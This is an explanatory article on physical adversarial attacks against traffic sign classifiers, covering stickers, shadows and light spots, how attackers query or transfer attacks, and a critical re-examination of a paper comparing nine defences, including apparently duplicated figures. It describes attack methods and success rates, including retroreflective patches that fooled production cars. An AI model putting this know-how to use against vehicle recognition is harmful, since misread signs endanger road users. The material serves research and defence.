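# Why defences for traffic sign recognition help against one physical attack and hurt against another

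## How are traffic sign classifiers attacked and defended?

Traffic sign recognition means finding the road signs in a camera image and identifying what each one means, such as "stop" or "speed limit 50". Cars use it to show the driver the current limit, and automated vehicles use it to decide when to brake. Neural networks now do nearly all of this work. They read ordinary signs very well, but a few stickers, a shadow or a bright spot in the right place can make them misread a sign that any driver would read correctly. Pavlitska, Lambing and Zöllner (2023) point out in *Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Recognition* that the camera has no backup for this task, because a lidar scanner, which measures distances with laser pulses, cannot correct a misread sign. Researchers have proposed many defences, but a defence often helps against one kind of alteration and hurts against another. Some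 also make the network worse at reading unaltered signs.

### From camera image to sign class

A complete traffic sign recognition system detects signs and classifies them. A detector searches the whole scene and draws a box around each sign. A classifier takes the contents of one box, scaled to a fixed size, scores every class on its list, and outputs the class with the highest score. Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues, in *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, describe two ways to build such a system. A single-stage system does both tasks in one network, which is efficient but loses accuracy as the number of classes grows. A two-stage system uses a detector that only separates signs from everything else, then a separate classifier that identifies each sign.

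An attack on a detector can make it miss a sign, while an attack on a classifier makes it misread the sign. Most of the literature concerns classifiers. Detectors were harder to fool at first. Pavlitska and colleagues recount that one group found in 2017 that standard detectors withstood existing stop-sign attacks. The group then managed to fool a detector, but only with large, visible patterns on the sign.

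Traffic sign classifiers are usually tested on the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), which contains 51,840 images in 43 classes (Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues, 2012). According to INI, the Bochum institute that compiled it, each image shows one sign with a border of about 10% around it, and image sizes range from 15×15 to 250×250 pixels. The dataset host Activeloop lists 39,209 training images and 12,630 test images. Hugging Face's copy has the same 12,630 test images but only 26,640 training images, so two papers that report using GTSRB may have trained on different images. One percentage point (pp) on the full test set is about 126 images.

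The 39,209 training images show only about 1,300 physical signs, because they come in tracks of 30 pictures of the same sign. The benchmark is nearly solved on unaltered images, for which INI lists 98.84% accuracy for human readers and 99.71% for the best network. INI's *The German Traffic Sign Detection Benchmark* is a separate set for detectors, with 900 full scenes that contain zero to six signs each.

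LISA is the American counterpart, with 47 classes and about 6,000 annotated images. Most of the images belong to a few classes, so researchers usually keep only the common ones. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) kept 17 classes, and most later work keeps 16.

Eykholt and colleagues also built the two small networks on which many later attacks were developed. LISA-CNN has three convolutional layers (layers that scan the image for local patterns) and a final layer that combines the results, and it classified 91% of its test images correctly. GTSRB-CNN, a somewhat larger design, reached 95.7%. Its data consists of German signs, except for the stop signs, which the team replaced with American ones because it had no German stop signs for its outdoor experiments. Newer studies use larger backbones, the main networks that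 turn an image into features for the final layer. Common choices are ResNet-18, a convolutional network, and ViT-B/16, a transformer that processes the image as a grid of patches.

### Three ways to alter a sign

The best-known sticker attack is RP2, short for Robust Physical Perturbations, from the same paper by Eykholt and colleagues. Write $x$ for the image of the sign, $\delta$ for a computed pattern, and $M$ for a mask that is 1 where the sticker sits and 0 everywhere else. The altered image is then

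$$x' = x + M \cdot \delta.$$

The attacker can choose any printable colour for each point inside the mask. The method computes one pattern that works on average over many distances, angles and lighting conditions, because these change as a car approaches the sign. LISA-CNN classified a real stop sign with black and white stickers as "speed limit 45" at all 15 camera positions in a stationary test and in 84.8% of the frames filmed from a moving car.

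A shadow adds no pattern of its own. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Shadows can be Dangerous*, convert the image to the LAB colour space, in which one channel, L, holds lightness and the other two hold colour. They choose a polygon $P$, in practice a triangle, and darken the part of it that falls on the sign, whose area the mask $M$ marks:

$$L'(i,j) = \begin{cases} k \cdot L(i,j) & \text{if } (i,j) \in P \cap M \\ L(i,j) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

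The colour channels do not change, and a smaller $k$ means a darker shadow. In photographs of real shadows, the team measured average ratios of 0.43 for lightness and 0.99 and 0.90 for the colour channels, so the formula is a fair approximation that ignores a slight colour shift. At $k = 0.43$, the attack succeeded on 98.23% of LISA images and 90.47% of GTSRB images. Even with a weak shadow, at $k = 0.70$, it succeeded on 72.71% of LISA images and 66.73% of GTSRB images. The team removed images that were already dark before running the attack.

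Hsiao, Huang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Natural Light Can Also be Dangerous* that the same formula with $k$ above 1 does not reproduce a bright spot. Light that falls on a sign washes out the red areas and produces reflections on the black print, and scaling the lightness channel does neither. They therefore trained a small network $G$ on pairs of images with and without a light spot, and used its output as the alteration: $x' = x + G(x, M)$, where the mask $M$ is now usually a circle. The result imitates sunlight, headlights or a flashlight. The attack succeeded on 65.1% of daytime images and 94.2% of night-time images against GTSRB-CNN, and on 82.2% and 87.3% against LISA-CNN. Hsiao and colleagues suspect that the day-night gap is smaller for LISA-CNN because LISA contains many night-time training images and GTSRB does not.

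The three attacks give the attacker very different amounts of freedom. With a sticker, the attacker can choose the colour of every point under the mask. A triangular shadow is defined by six numbers, the coordinates of its corners (its darkness depends on the scene), and a circular light spot by three. The success of attacks with so few parameters suggests that the networks depend heavily on brightness relations that ordinary weather can disturb. Hsiao and colleagues similarly warn that such misreadings may happen without an attacker.

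Other optical attacks use projectors, visible laser beams or infrared light that a camera registers but people cannot see, as in *Invisible Reflections* (2024) and the work of Zimmer and colleagues.

Most studies of defences simulate these attacks on stored images, so they don't show how well the attacks would work on a road. Some attacks have worked outside simulation. Hsiao and colleagues fooled their classifier on all four real signs they tried. *Trapped by Their Own Light* (2025) reports that patches of retroreflective material, which sends headlight beams back towards the car, fooled the built-in sign recognition of two cars from 2024, a Toyota and a Nissan, with success rates of at least 60%.

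### What the attacker knows

A threat model specifies which changes an attacker may make and what the attacker knows about the network. Yan and Yin (2025), in *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving*, sort attacks by that knowledge. In a white-box attack, such as RP2, the attacker has the network itself and can calculate how each pixel influences the output. Eykholt and colleagues assume this access because someone could reconstruct a close copy of a car's network from its behaviour, and because a defence should be tested against a strong attacker.

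An attacker who doesn't have a copy of the network can still send it images and observe its outputs. If the network returns its scores, the attacker can alter an image slightly, check whether the score of the correct class falls, and keep adjusting it. If the network returns only the winning class, each query gives the attacker less information. The shadow and natural-light attacks both use scores and need few queries. At $k = 0.43$, Zhong and colleagues needed an average of 91 queries against LISA-CNN and 127 against GTSRB-CNN. It is less certain whether an outsider could get scores from a real car, though Zimmer and colleagues suggest a debug interface as one route.

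A transfer attack needs no access to the target. The attacker computes the altered image against one network and uses it on another. The two networks often make the same mistake, but not reliably, so high accuracy in a defence study may partly reflect poor transfer. In *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles*, MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and Pesé (2026) computed their attacked images once, against GTSRB-CNN and LISA-CNN, and then tested every defended network on the same images. Their ResNet-18 with no defence still classified 61.4% of the shadowed GTSRB images correctly. When Zhong and colleagues searched for shadows directly against GTSRB-CNN, it classified only 9.5% correctly. The two studies may have selected their images differently, so the gap is only rough evidence that direct attacks are stronger, as one would expect. An adaptive attack,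 which is computed against the defended network and takes the defence into account, is a harder test than a transfer attack.

### Where a defence can act

Some defences change how the network learns. The mild ones are general training techniques, such as label smoothing, which replaces the target "100% stop sign" with something like 90%, and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. Adversarial training goes further and trains the network on attacked images, which are recomputed against the network as it learns. Wang, Mayor and colleagues (2022), in *Shadows Aren't So Dangerous After All*, combine training on randomly shadowed signs with an extra input channel, a black-and-white map of the sign's edges or of its locally brighter and darker areas. They reason that a shadow changes brightness across a region but leaves most of the symbol's outlines in place.

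An input filter modifies every image before it reaches the classifier and leaves training unchanged. JPEG compression discards fine detail, median filtering replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, bit-depth reduction allows fewer brightness levels, and histogram equalisation spreads the brightness values more evenly. Filters take little computation and work with any network, but they also alter images that nobody has attacked, which are the great majority.

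Other defences act at the moment of prediction. Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of the image and takes the most frequent answer. Yan and Yin explain that its appeal is a mathematical guarantee that, with high probability, no alteration below a certain total size can change the answer. The guarantee does not cover larger alterations, such as a shadow across half a sign. Prediction-time defences are not always clearly distinct from input filters. MohajerAnsari and colleagues list random resizing and padding under prediction time in their table and under preprocessing in their text.

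A more targeted approach looks for the altered region. Zimmer and colleagues built a detector for infrared patterns on signs that reached an F1 score of up to 99%. The F1 score accounts for both missed attacks and false alarms. Detection alone can show that something is wrong with a sign, but not what the sign means. To try to recover the meaning as well, *Secure Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) proposes inpainting, which fills the region hit by a light patch with reconstructed content before classification.

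The remaining option is to change the physical setting. *Trapped by Their Own Light* puts polarising filters on both the camera and the light source, and reports that this stopped at least 75% of the retroreflective attacks on stop and speed-limit signs. In principle, a road authority could also redesign signs so that a small alteration no longer makes one class of sign look like another, though that would take far longer than a software update.

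The choice of backbone also affects robustness, though it isn't usually counted as a defence. *Traffic Sign Recognition Under Visual Perturbations* (Khan, Choi and colleagues, 2025) compared the effects of shadows, light patches and simulated obstructions on several networks. Networks with spatial transformers, modules that learn to realign the sign before the network classifies it, were the most robust, particularly to changes of light.

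### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and the two trade-offs

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered sign images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under attack, and it means little unless the attack is named. Many papers instead report the attack success rate, which takes care to convert into robust accuracy.

Wang and colleagues calculate robust accuracy by subtracting the attack success rate from 100%, which is correct if that rate is the share of all test images that the network misreads. Eykholt and colleagues calculate the success rate only over images that the network read correctly before the attack. If the network has clean accuracy $c$ and this success rate is $s$, robust accuracy is $c(1-s)$, provided that no alteration corrects an earlier mistake. With $c = 95\%$ and $s = 40\%$, robust accuracy is 57%, whereas subtracting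 $s$ from 100% would give 60%.

Success rates for targeted attacks can be even more misleading, because an attack counts as successful only if the network outputs the particular wrong class that the attacker wanted. Eykholt and colleagues report a targeted success rate of 73.33% for an altered right-turn sign, or 11 of 15 camera positions. The network also misclassified the sign at the other four positions, but as something other than the target class, so its robust accuracy was zero.

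Let $\Delta$ be the change in a model's accuracy, in pp, when a defence is added. The defence has a trade-off between attack types if $\Delta$ is positive under one attack and negative under another, and a trade-off with clean accuracy if $\Delta$ is positive under some attack and negative on unaltered signs. JPEG compression showed both trade-offs when MohajerAnsari and colleagues added it to a ResNet-18 on GTSRB. Accuracy rose by 8.7 pp under stickers but fell by 11.8 pp under shadows and by 1.8 pp on clean images.

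## What happened when nine defences met the same three attacks?

JPEG compression is one of nine defences that MohajerAnsari and colleagues tested on the same attacked images. Their comparison covers four backbones and two datasets, and appears to be the broadest of its kind for traffic signs. The two result tables give the change in accuracy for 288 combinations of defence, backbone, dataset and image type (clean, light, shadow or RP2 stickers), and accuracy fell in 213 of them. The gains under stickers almost never carry over from one dataset to the other, and several figures are hard to explain. The comparison is therefore much stronger evidence for a few general conclusions than for any particular number.

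### How the comparison works

The team first trained an undefended baseline network for each backbone on unaltered signs. Besides ResNet-18 and ViT-B/16, the backbones included ResNet-34, a deeper version of ResNet-18, and Swin-T, a transformer. Swin-T compares image patches only within small windows, and shifts the windows from layer to layer so information can spread across the image. The baselines correctly classified 96.0% to 99.5% of clean GTSRB images and 98.6% to 99.3% of clean images from the 16-class version of LISA.

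All the attacks are transfer attacks from GTSRB-CNN or LISA-CNN. Every defence therefore faces identical images, which makes the comparison fair in that respect. But nobody searched for a shadow that fools a ResNet-18 specifically, with or without a JPEG filter, and MohajerAnsari and colleagues leave tests against attackers with direct access to the network for future work. A gain in their tables therefore means that a defence helped against an attacker who knew nothing about it.

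Three of the nine defences change the training: label smoothing, dropout, and Gaussian augmentation, which adds blur and noise to the training images.

Five others alter the image before classification: JPEG compression, histogram equalisation, median filtering over 3×3 pixels, bit-depth reduction, and random resizing and padding. Bit-depth reduction here keeps 3 to 5 bits per colour channel, which leaves 8 to 32 brightness levels instead of 256. Random resizing and padding scales the image by a random amount and fills the border to restore the original size. The ninth defence is randomised smoothing, which takes a vote over noisy copies of the image.

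Only the three training methods need a new network. The other six use the baseline network, which was trained without filtered or noisy images. A developer who wanted a JPEG filter in a car would probably train the network on compressed images too, so some of the losses below may come from the lack of such training rather than from the filter.

For each defence, the team tried several settings and reported the best-performing one. This makes the large losses puzzling, because a developer can turn most of these defences down until they do almost nothing. For example, JPEG at the highest quality barely changes an image, and label smoothing with a target of 0.999 barely changes the labels. At such settings, accuracy should be close to the baseline. Where the best setting still lost 20 pp, the search probably did not include such weak settings, or "best" meant something other than the accuracy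 in that column, such as an average over several columns.

The comparison leaves out adversarial training because the team allowed only clean images in training. The rule is consistent, but it excludes the defence that developers use most. *Toward Inherently Robust VLMs Against Visual Perception Attacks*, an earlier paper by MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues in the same group, tested adversarial training on two other networks. Under shadows, it raised the accuracy of YOLOv5-cls, a convolutional classifier, from about 56% to 69%, and that of ViT-small, a small transformer, from 23% to 60%. Their clean accuracy fell from about 95% to 74% and from 96% to 68%, respectively. The largest gain by any of the nine defences in the newer comparison is 9.7 percentage points. That comparison therefore covers low-overhead, general-purpose defences and doesn't show how much robustness a developer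 could get by giving up a lot of clean accuracy.

### Gains and losses on German signs

The table below gives the GTSRB results for one convolutional network and one transformer. The first row shows the baseline's accuracy in per cent, and the other rows show the change from the baseline in percentage points.

| Defence | ResNet-18: clean | light | shadow | RP2 | ViT-B/16: clean | light | shadow | RP2 |
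|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (accuracy, %) | 96.0 | 75.8 | 61.4 | 50.4 | 99.0 | 71.1 | 68.1 | 58.9 |
| Label smoothing | +0.2 | −3.7 | −3.7 | −2.7 | −4.5 | −11.0 | −18.7 | −4.2 |
| Gaussian augmentation | −3.2 | −7.1 | −12.6 | −6.1 | −6.5 | −14.5 | −23.3 | −2.9 |
| Dropout | −2.2 | −1.1 | −8.3 | −7.3 | −5.2 | −18.2 | −20.2 | −2.0 |
| JPEG compression | −1.8 | −4.6 | −11.8 | +8.7 | +0.1 | −2.3 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
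| Bit-depth reduction | 0.0 | −0.2 | −0.3 | −4.7 | +0.5 | −4.7 | −2.9 | +9.0 |
| Median filtering | −4.8 | −7.5 | −12.8 | −5.8 | −2.6 | −2.5 | −5.8 | +7.4 |
| Random resizing and padding | −22.0 | −8.3 | −29.4 | +0.7 | −3.0 | −0.3 | −11.5 | −2.2 |
| Histogram equalisation | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | −0.1 | +0.6 | +5.2 | +4.5 | −0.1 |
| Randomised smoothing | −3.7 | −6.8 | −11.7 | +0.4 | −0.5 | +1.7 | +3.6 | −6.6 |

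The trade-off is clearest for JPEG compression on ResNet-18. It raised accuracy under stickers from 50.4% to 59.2% but lowered accuracy under shadows from 61.4% to 49.6%. This left the network about as weak against shadows as it had been against stickers, which were its worst attack without the defence. On ViT-B/16, JPEG compression barely changed accuracy under either attack.

Random resizing lowered accuracy on clean images more than any other defence. On German signs, ResNet-18 lost 22.0 pp and ResNet-34 lost 22.6 pp, so both misclassified about one unaltered sign in four. The transformers lost much less, 4.2 pp for Swin-T and 3.0 pp for ViT-B/16, and on LISA no backbone lost more than 2.0 pp.

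The training methods did worst on ViT-B/16. Label smoothing, Gaussian augmentation and dropout have little in common, yet each lowered its accuracy under shadows by around 20 pp on GTSRB. On LISA, the losses were 37.8, 23.2 and 28.8 pp under shadows and 32.7, 21.6 and 28.1 pp under light spots, while clean accuracy fell by at most 1.5 pp. A shared cause seems at least as likely as three separate mechanisms, for example a training schedule that suits the baseline ViT-B/16 but not a retrained one. All methods used the same schedule, which makes the comparison even-handed but means the schedule wasn't adjusted for backbones that might need different settings.

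Histogram equalisation and bit-depth reduction barely reduce accuracy on clean GTSRB images. Histogram equalisation also does the least harm under attack. Its largest loss in either table is 1.3 pp, under the light-based attack on LISA. However, most of the doubtful figures discussed below are in its row.

The next table counts the positive and negative changes across all nine defences and four backbones. Each cell covers 36 changes, one for each combination of defence and backbone, and the median is their middle value.

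| Images | GTSRB: gains / losses | GTSRB: median change (pp) | LISA: gains / losses | LISA: median change (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 6 / 30 | −2.1 | 10 / 26 | −0.2 |
| Light | 6 / 30 | −3.1 | 14 / 22 | −0.4 |
| Shadow | 5 / 31 | −8.2 | 17 / 19 | −0.5 |
| RP2 | 8 / 28 | −1.2 | 9 / 27 | −0.4 |

On German signs, a typical defence from this list did far more harm under shadows than under stickers. On American signs, the typical change was close to zero under all three attacks, and gains were most common under shadows.

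A count like this can hide trade-offs, because a gain and a loss may belong to different networks. In 29 of the 72 combinations of defence, backbone and dataset, the defence lowered accuracy under all three attacks. In 40, it helped under at least one attack and hurt under at least one other. Many of those changes are tiny, and only 16 combinations, 7 on GTSRB and 9 on LISA, had both a gain and a loss of at least 1 pp.

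Only three combinations improved accuracy under all three attacks, all on LISA: Gaussian augmentation on ResNet-34, histogram equalisation on ResNet-34, and JPEG compression on ViT-B/16. JPEG's gain under RP2 was just 0.18 pp. Defences simply made the network worse almost as often as they helped against one attack and hurt against another, so the common description of them as a trade-off is slightly too favourable.

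### The same defence on another backbone or dataset

A developer would choose JPEG compression against stickers and avoid bit-depth reduction based on the ResNet-18 columns, but would do the opposite based on the ViT-B/16 columns. The next table shows the changes under RP2, in percentage points, for the three filters whose effect depends most on the backbone.

| Filter and dataset | ResNet-18 | ResNet-34 | Swin-T | ViT-B/16 |
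|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bit-depth reduction, GTSRB | −4.72 | −2.73 | +4.20 | +9.03 |
| Bit-depth reduction, LISA | +1.54 | +1.95 | −0.71 | −6.03 |
| Median filtering, GTSRB | −5.83 | −9.35 | +1.05 | +7.41 |
| Median filtering, LISA | −2.70 | −5.55 | −5.32 | −5.32 |
| JPEG compression, GTSRB | +8.74 | +4.57 | −8.96 | −0.77 |
| JPEG compression, LISA | −1.28 | −6.79 | −0.27 | +0.18 |

Whether a defence helps against stickers depends on the dataset as well as the network, so differences in how transformers and convolutional networks process an image don't seem to fully explain the results. On GTSRB, bit-depth reduction and median filtering help transformers, and JPEG compression helps convolutional networks. On LISA, the effect of bit-depth reduction reverses for all four backbones, median filtering hurts every one of them, and JPEG compression makes ResNet-34 6.79 percentage points worse, compared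 with a 4.57-point gain on GTSRB.

Across the nine defences and three attacks, 37 of 108 changes differ in sign between the two datasets. The results are least stable under RP2, the sticker attack, where eight changes are positive on GTSRB but only one of those is also positive on LISA. That exception is randomised smoothing on ResNet-18, which gains 0.43 pp on GTSRB and 0.18 pp on LISA, but the LISA network now misclassifies most clean signs. Under the light and shadow attacks, ten of the eleven gains on GTSRB recur on LISA. Histogram equalisation accounts for five of those ten, though two of its GTSRB gains are only 0.001 pp.

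These results don't show what causes the reversals. Changing the dataset changes the design of the signs and the number of classes. It also changes the attack, because the stickers for LISA were computed against a different network. Bit-depth reduction might well remove whatever makes the GTSRB-CNN stickers work but not whatever makes the LISA-CNN stickers work. Testing the GTSRB-CNN stickers and a second set from another network on the same German signs would separate the effect of the stickers from that of the dataset.

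The choice of backbone can matter more than any of the nine defences. On GTSRB, replacing the undefended ResNet-18 with an undefended Swin-T raises accuracy by 16.5 pp under RP2, 9.7 pp under shadows and 3.5 pp on clean images, and leaves accuracy under light almost unchanged. No added defence comes close to these gains. On LISA, however, the same replacement raises accuracy by only 1.5 pp under RP2 and lowers it by 7.6 pp under light. Part of the advantage on GTSRB may arise because alterations computed against GTSRB-CNN, a convolutional network, transfer better to other convolutional networks than to transformers.

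### Do the tables hold up?

MohajerAnsari and colleagues write that input filters "consistently hurt shadow accuracy", but 13 of the 40 entries for filters under shadows in their tables show gains, 4 on GTSRB and 9 on LISA. The claim is close to true for JPEG compression, median filtering and random resizing, which together lowered accuracy in 22 of 24 entries. It is wrong for histogram equalisation, which accounts for 7 of the 13 gains, and too strong for bit-depth reduction, which raised accuracy in 4 of 8 entries.

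The paper's discussion also reports ViT-B/16's losses of 37.83 and 23.18 pp on LISA as losses under light. The table lists those figures under shadow and gives the losses under light as 32.71 and 21.59 pp. The network did very badly by either set of figures, so this slip changes little.

The result for randomised smoothing has a more serious weakness. This method takes a vote over the network's predictions on noisy copies of an image, so developers normally train the network on noisy images first. The comparison instead adds smoothing only at prediction time, to a network that never learned to deal with noise, so the result is not a fair test of randomised smoothing as a defence.

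On LISA, smoothing reduced ResNet-18's clean accuracy by 71.8 pp, to 27.6%. MohajerAnsari and colleagues interpret this as instability on that dataset, but ResNet-34, which has nearly the same design, lost only 0.02 pp on the same images. The difference could be due to a noise level just above what ResNet-18 tolerates, or to a fault in a single run.

The collapsed network also classified more signs correctly with RP2 stickers (51.7%) than when they were clean (27.6%) or shadowed (0.8%). This is strange, because stickers computed to cause errors should not nearly double a network's accuracy. Random resizing on GTSRB had a milder version of this effect, lowering ResNet-18's accuracy by 22.0 pp on clean images but raising it by 0.7 pp under RP2. Both results would make sense if the RP2 images were not altered copies of the clean test images. The description of the attack suggests this, since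 it mentions a set of victim images taken from varying angles and distances. If the RP2 images show a different selection of signs, perhaps dominated by a few classes, a broken network that keeps predicting one of those classes would score well on them. The RP2 column would then still be useful for comparing defences with one another, but not for comparing stickers with clean images or shadows.

Eight entries in the histogram equalisation row are plus or minus 0.001 pp, which seems too small to be a difference between two accuracies on the same images. A network that classifies $k$ of $n$ images correctly has an accuracy of $k/n$, so any such difference must be a whole multiple of $1/n$. The full GTSRB test set has 12,630 images, so one image is about 0.008 pp, and 0.001 pp would be about an eighth of an image.

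A different test split doesn't explain the repeated 0.001 pp change. The other small changes in the GTSRB table suggest that the team used a smaller test set of about 10,300 images, where one image corresponds to 0.0097 pp. The changes of 0.010, 0.029, 0.039, 0.048 and 0.058 pp would then equal one, three, four, five and six images. On such a set, 0.001 pp is a tenth of an image. Averaging over ten training runs could produce a value that small, but it would be very unlikely to produce the same value eight times.

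Perhaps 0.001 stands for "no change". The paper cites a contrast-limited form of histogram equalisation, which leaves an image nearly as it was when the limit is low. If the search over settings arrived at a very low limit for the ResNets, the filter would have done nothing there, and the entries would be evidence only about an inactive filter. The tally above would then give them too much weight by counting them as gains and losses.

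Some LISA results are based on few images. All nine changes under the shadow attack for ResNet-18 on LISA are multiples of 0.134 pp, which fits a set of 744 images. On a set that size, a change of 1 pp is seven or eight images. The tables have no error margins, and retraining a network from a different random starting point can easily change the results for that many images. Retraining noise can't explain the large LISA losses, but it could explain many of the sign changes between the datasets, although the reversal for bit-depth reduction on ViT-B/16, from +9.03 to −6.03 pp, looks too large for that.

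A few other entries are unusual. Excluding RP2, five of the 216 changes reported to three decimals are whole numbers, such as +3.000 and −13.000, when about 0.2 would be expected by chance. Median filtering lowers shadow accuracy on GTSRB by exactly 12.841 pp for both ResNets, though their baselines differ by 4.7 pp. Adding the reported gains to the baselines gives LAMDA, the group's own training method, 99.99% clean accuracy on GTSRB with all four backbones, above the 99.71% that INI lists for its best network. Rounding, provisional values or an easier test split might each explain some of this, and these patterns don't show which entries, if any, are wrong.

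### An overlap with an earlier paper

In the earlier paper on vision-language models, MohajerAnsari and colleagues tested six of the same defences on YOLOv5-cls and ViT-small, using clean and shadowed GTSRB images. Half of the results reappear in the newer comparison under the names of other networks. Each cell below gives the change in percentage points, first from the earlier paper and then from the newer one.

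| Defence | YOLOv5-cls / ResNet-18: clean | shadow | ViT-small / Swin-T: clean | shadow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label smoothing | +0.87 / +0.20 | −3.71 / −3.71 | −2.47 / −2.47 | −11.71 / −11.71 |
| Dropout | −3.17 / −2.17 | −8.26 / −8.26 | −1.85 / −1.85 | −10.06 / −10.06 |
| JPEG compression | −2.81 / −1.81 | −11.79 / −11.79 | −1.74 / −0.74 | −8.03 / −8.03 |
| Bit-depth reduction | −1.75 / −0.05 | −0.95 / −0.35 | −0.53 / −0.05 | +2.27 / +2.27 |
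| Random resizing | −22.00 / −22.00 | −25.42 / −29.42 | −4.22 / −4.22 | −14.53 / −14.53 |
| Histogram equalisation | +1.59 / 0.00 | −0.82 / 0.00 | −1.03 / 0.00 | +1.12 / +3.00 |

In 12 of the 24 pairs, the two values are identical to two decimals (four pairs for the convolutional networks and eight for the transformers). In another four, the values differ by exactly 1.00 or 4.00, so their decimals agree. The remaining eight pairs show neither pattern. Chance cannot plausibly explain so many matches, because two unrelated experiments would rarely agree to a hundredth of a point even once.

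The baselines differ, which suggests that the two papers did not merely use different names for the same networks. Under shadows, the undefended ViT-small classified 23.1% of the images correctly, and the undefended Swin-T 71.1%. A loss of 11.71 pp cuts ViT-small's accuracy by about half, to 11.4%, but leaves Swin-T at 59.4%. There is no obvious reason why label smoothing should lower both networks' accuracy by the same number of points, and it is even harder to explain why dropout, JPEG compression, bit-depth reduction and random resizing should do so too.

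The abbreviation RRP means different things in the two papers. In the earlier paper, it stands for random resized cropping, which the team says can cut off the parts of a sign that identify it. In the newer paper, it stands for random resizing and padding, which keeps the whole sign in the picture. Yet three of the four values in the RRP row are the same in both papers. Cropping would explain more naturally than padding why a network suddenly misreads a quarter of all clean signs, so the much-cited 22 pp drop in accuracy may come from cropping rather than the padding named in the newer table.

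The newer paper describes its nine defences as reimplemented and trained under identical budgets, and it does not comment on the overlap. There may be an innocent explanation. The team may have reused earlier runs and updated the baselines and names, or built the new table from the old one and replaced only some of the values. The earlier paper may also contain a mistake, such as mislabelled networks. The published figures do not favour any of these explanations. If stored predictions for each image were available, anyone could recompute the changes and settle the matter quickly.

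### What remains without the exact figures

The overlap affects the clean and shadow columns for ResNet-18 and Swin-T on GTSRB. The trade-off between attack types remains even if both backbones are excluded on that dataset. This exclusion leaves 54 of the 72 combinations, and 14 of those show a gain of at least 1 pp under one attack and a loss of at least 1 pp under another. On GTSRB, JPEG compression still helps ResNet-34 against stickers (+4.6 pp) and hurts it under shadows (−8.2 pp). On LISA, bit-depth reduction helps ViT-B/16 under shadows (+8.0 pp) and hurts it under stickers (−6.0 pp).

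Two negative results are also fairly secure. Random resizing lowered accuracy under light and under shadows on every backbone and both datasets, 16 times out of 16, and median filtering did so 15 times out of 16. Both findings hold when only the direction of the change is considered, and when the two affected backbones are excluded. They apply to networks that had not been trained on resized or smoothed signs, and a developer could try to reduce the losses by adding such images to the training data.

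A recommendation like "use JPEG compression against stickers" has no such support. It rests on results from two convolutional networks on one dataset, and both networks lost accuracy with the same filter on the other dataset. The comparison gives developers good reason to test a filter on the exact network, signs and attacks that matter to them, but it does little to help them predict the result.

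These results still have little independent confirmation. The closest study, Khan and colleagues' comparison of networks, is relevant to the finding that robustness depends on the backbone, but it does not test a set of added defences against the same attacks. No other group appears to have published such a test for traffic signs in 2025 or 2026.

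## Why does a filter that weakens stickers fail against shadows?

The usual explanation is that JPEG compression smooths away fine patterns, so it should weaken a sticker that depends on them but do little to a shadow, which darkens a large part of the sign evenly. The claim about shadows follows almost directly from how such filters work, but the claim about stickers has much weaker support, because a sticker that fools a network from across the street can't depend on very fine detail either.

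### Fine detail and broad changes of brightness

Spatial frequency describes how quickly brightness changes from one point of an image to the next. A one-pixel speckle has a lot of high-frequency content, and a gradual darkening has almost none. Any row of $N$ pixels $x_0, \dots, x_{N-1}$ is a sum of $N$ cosine waves, from a constant up to a wave that changes sign at every pixel. The discrete cosine transform, which is also the core of JPEG, gives the strength of wave $k$:

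$$X_k = \lambda_k \sum_{n=0}^{N-1} x_n \cos\frac{(2n+1)k\pi}{2N}, \qquad \lambda_0 = \sqrt{1/N}, \quad \lambda_k = \sqrt{2/N} \text{ for } k > 0.$$

The squares of these strengths have the same sum as the squares of the pixel values. This sum, called the energy, lets us measure what share of an alteration lies at low frequencies. In a row of eight pixels, the three lowest frequencies hold 35% of the energy of one bright pixel near the middle, 68% of that of a bar two pixels wide, and 91% of that of a shadow over half the row. The other 9% of the shadow's energy comes from its sharp border.

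Signs consist mostly of broad shapes, such as a red rim around a white field. A filter can therefore remove high frequencies with moderate loss, but it can't remove a shadow's frequencies without also removing much of the sign.

### What each filter removes

The table shows how a median filter changes four short rows of brightness values. The filter here sorts three neighbouring values and takes the middle one. The value 43 represents a surface of brightness 100 when an average shadow falls on it.

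| Pattern | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Bright speckle | 100, 100, 180, 100, 100 | 100, 100, 100, 100, 100 |
| Edge of a shadow | 100, 100, 43, 43, 43 | 100, 100, 43, 43, 43 |
| Thin stroke of a digit | 100, 100, 20, 100, 100 | 100, 100, 100, 100, 100 |
| Sticker two pixels wide | 100, 180, 180, 100, 100 | 100, 180, 180, 100, 100 |

The filter removes the speckle but not the shadow, and it also deletes the thin stroke. In two dimensions, a line one pixel wide fills only three of the nine positions in a 3×3 window and vanishes, while a line two pixels wide fills six and survives. The filter trims the corners of a triangular shadow and leaves the rest unchanged.

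The filter does more damage to a clean sign when the sign is fewer pixels across. The smallest GTSRB images are 15 pixels across, so a digit's strokes may be only one pixel wide. If the system enlarges the image before filtering, the same strokes cover many pixels and the filter does almost no harm.

JPEG divides the image into 8×8-pixel blocks and computes the strengths of 64 wave patterns in each. It then divides each strength by a step size and rounds the result to a whole number, which the software opening the image multiplies by the same step size. Any strength below half a step becomes zero. In the JPEG standard's example table for brightness, the step is 16 for the block's average and 99 for the finest pattern.

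A single pixel that is 80 units too bright adds at most 20 to any of the 64 strengths. On a flat background, JPEG rounds more than half of these contributions to zero. A shadow that darkens the whole block from 100 to 43 changes the strength for average brightness by 456, which is more than 28 rounding steps, so JPEG leaves the shadow almost unchanged. On a clean sign, the same rounding blurs the edges of letters and leaves faint ripples beside them.

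Bit-depth reduction acts on each pixel's brightness values, not on spatial frequency. With three bits per channel, all values within a band of 32 become the same. A change from 100 to 105 disappears because both values lie in the band from 96 to 127, but a change from 100 to 43 remains, and so does a black or white sticker. Clean signs also lose gentle shading and some colour differences.

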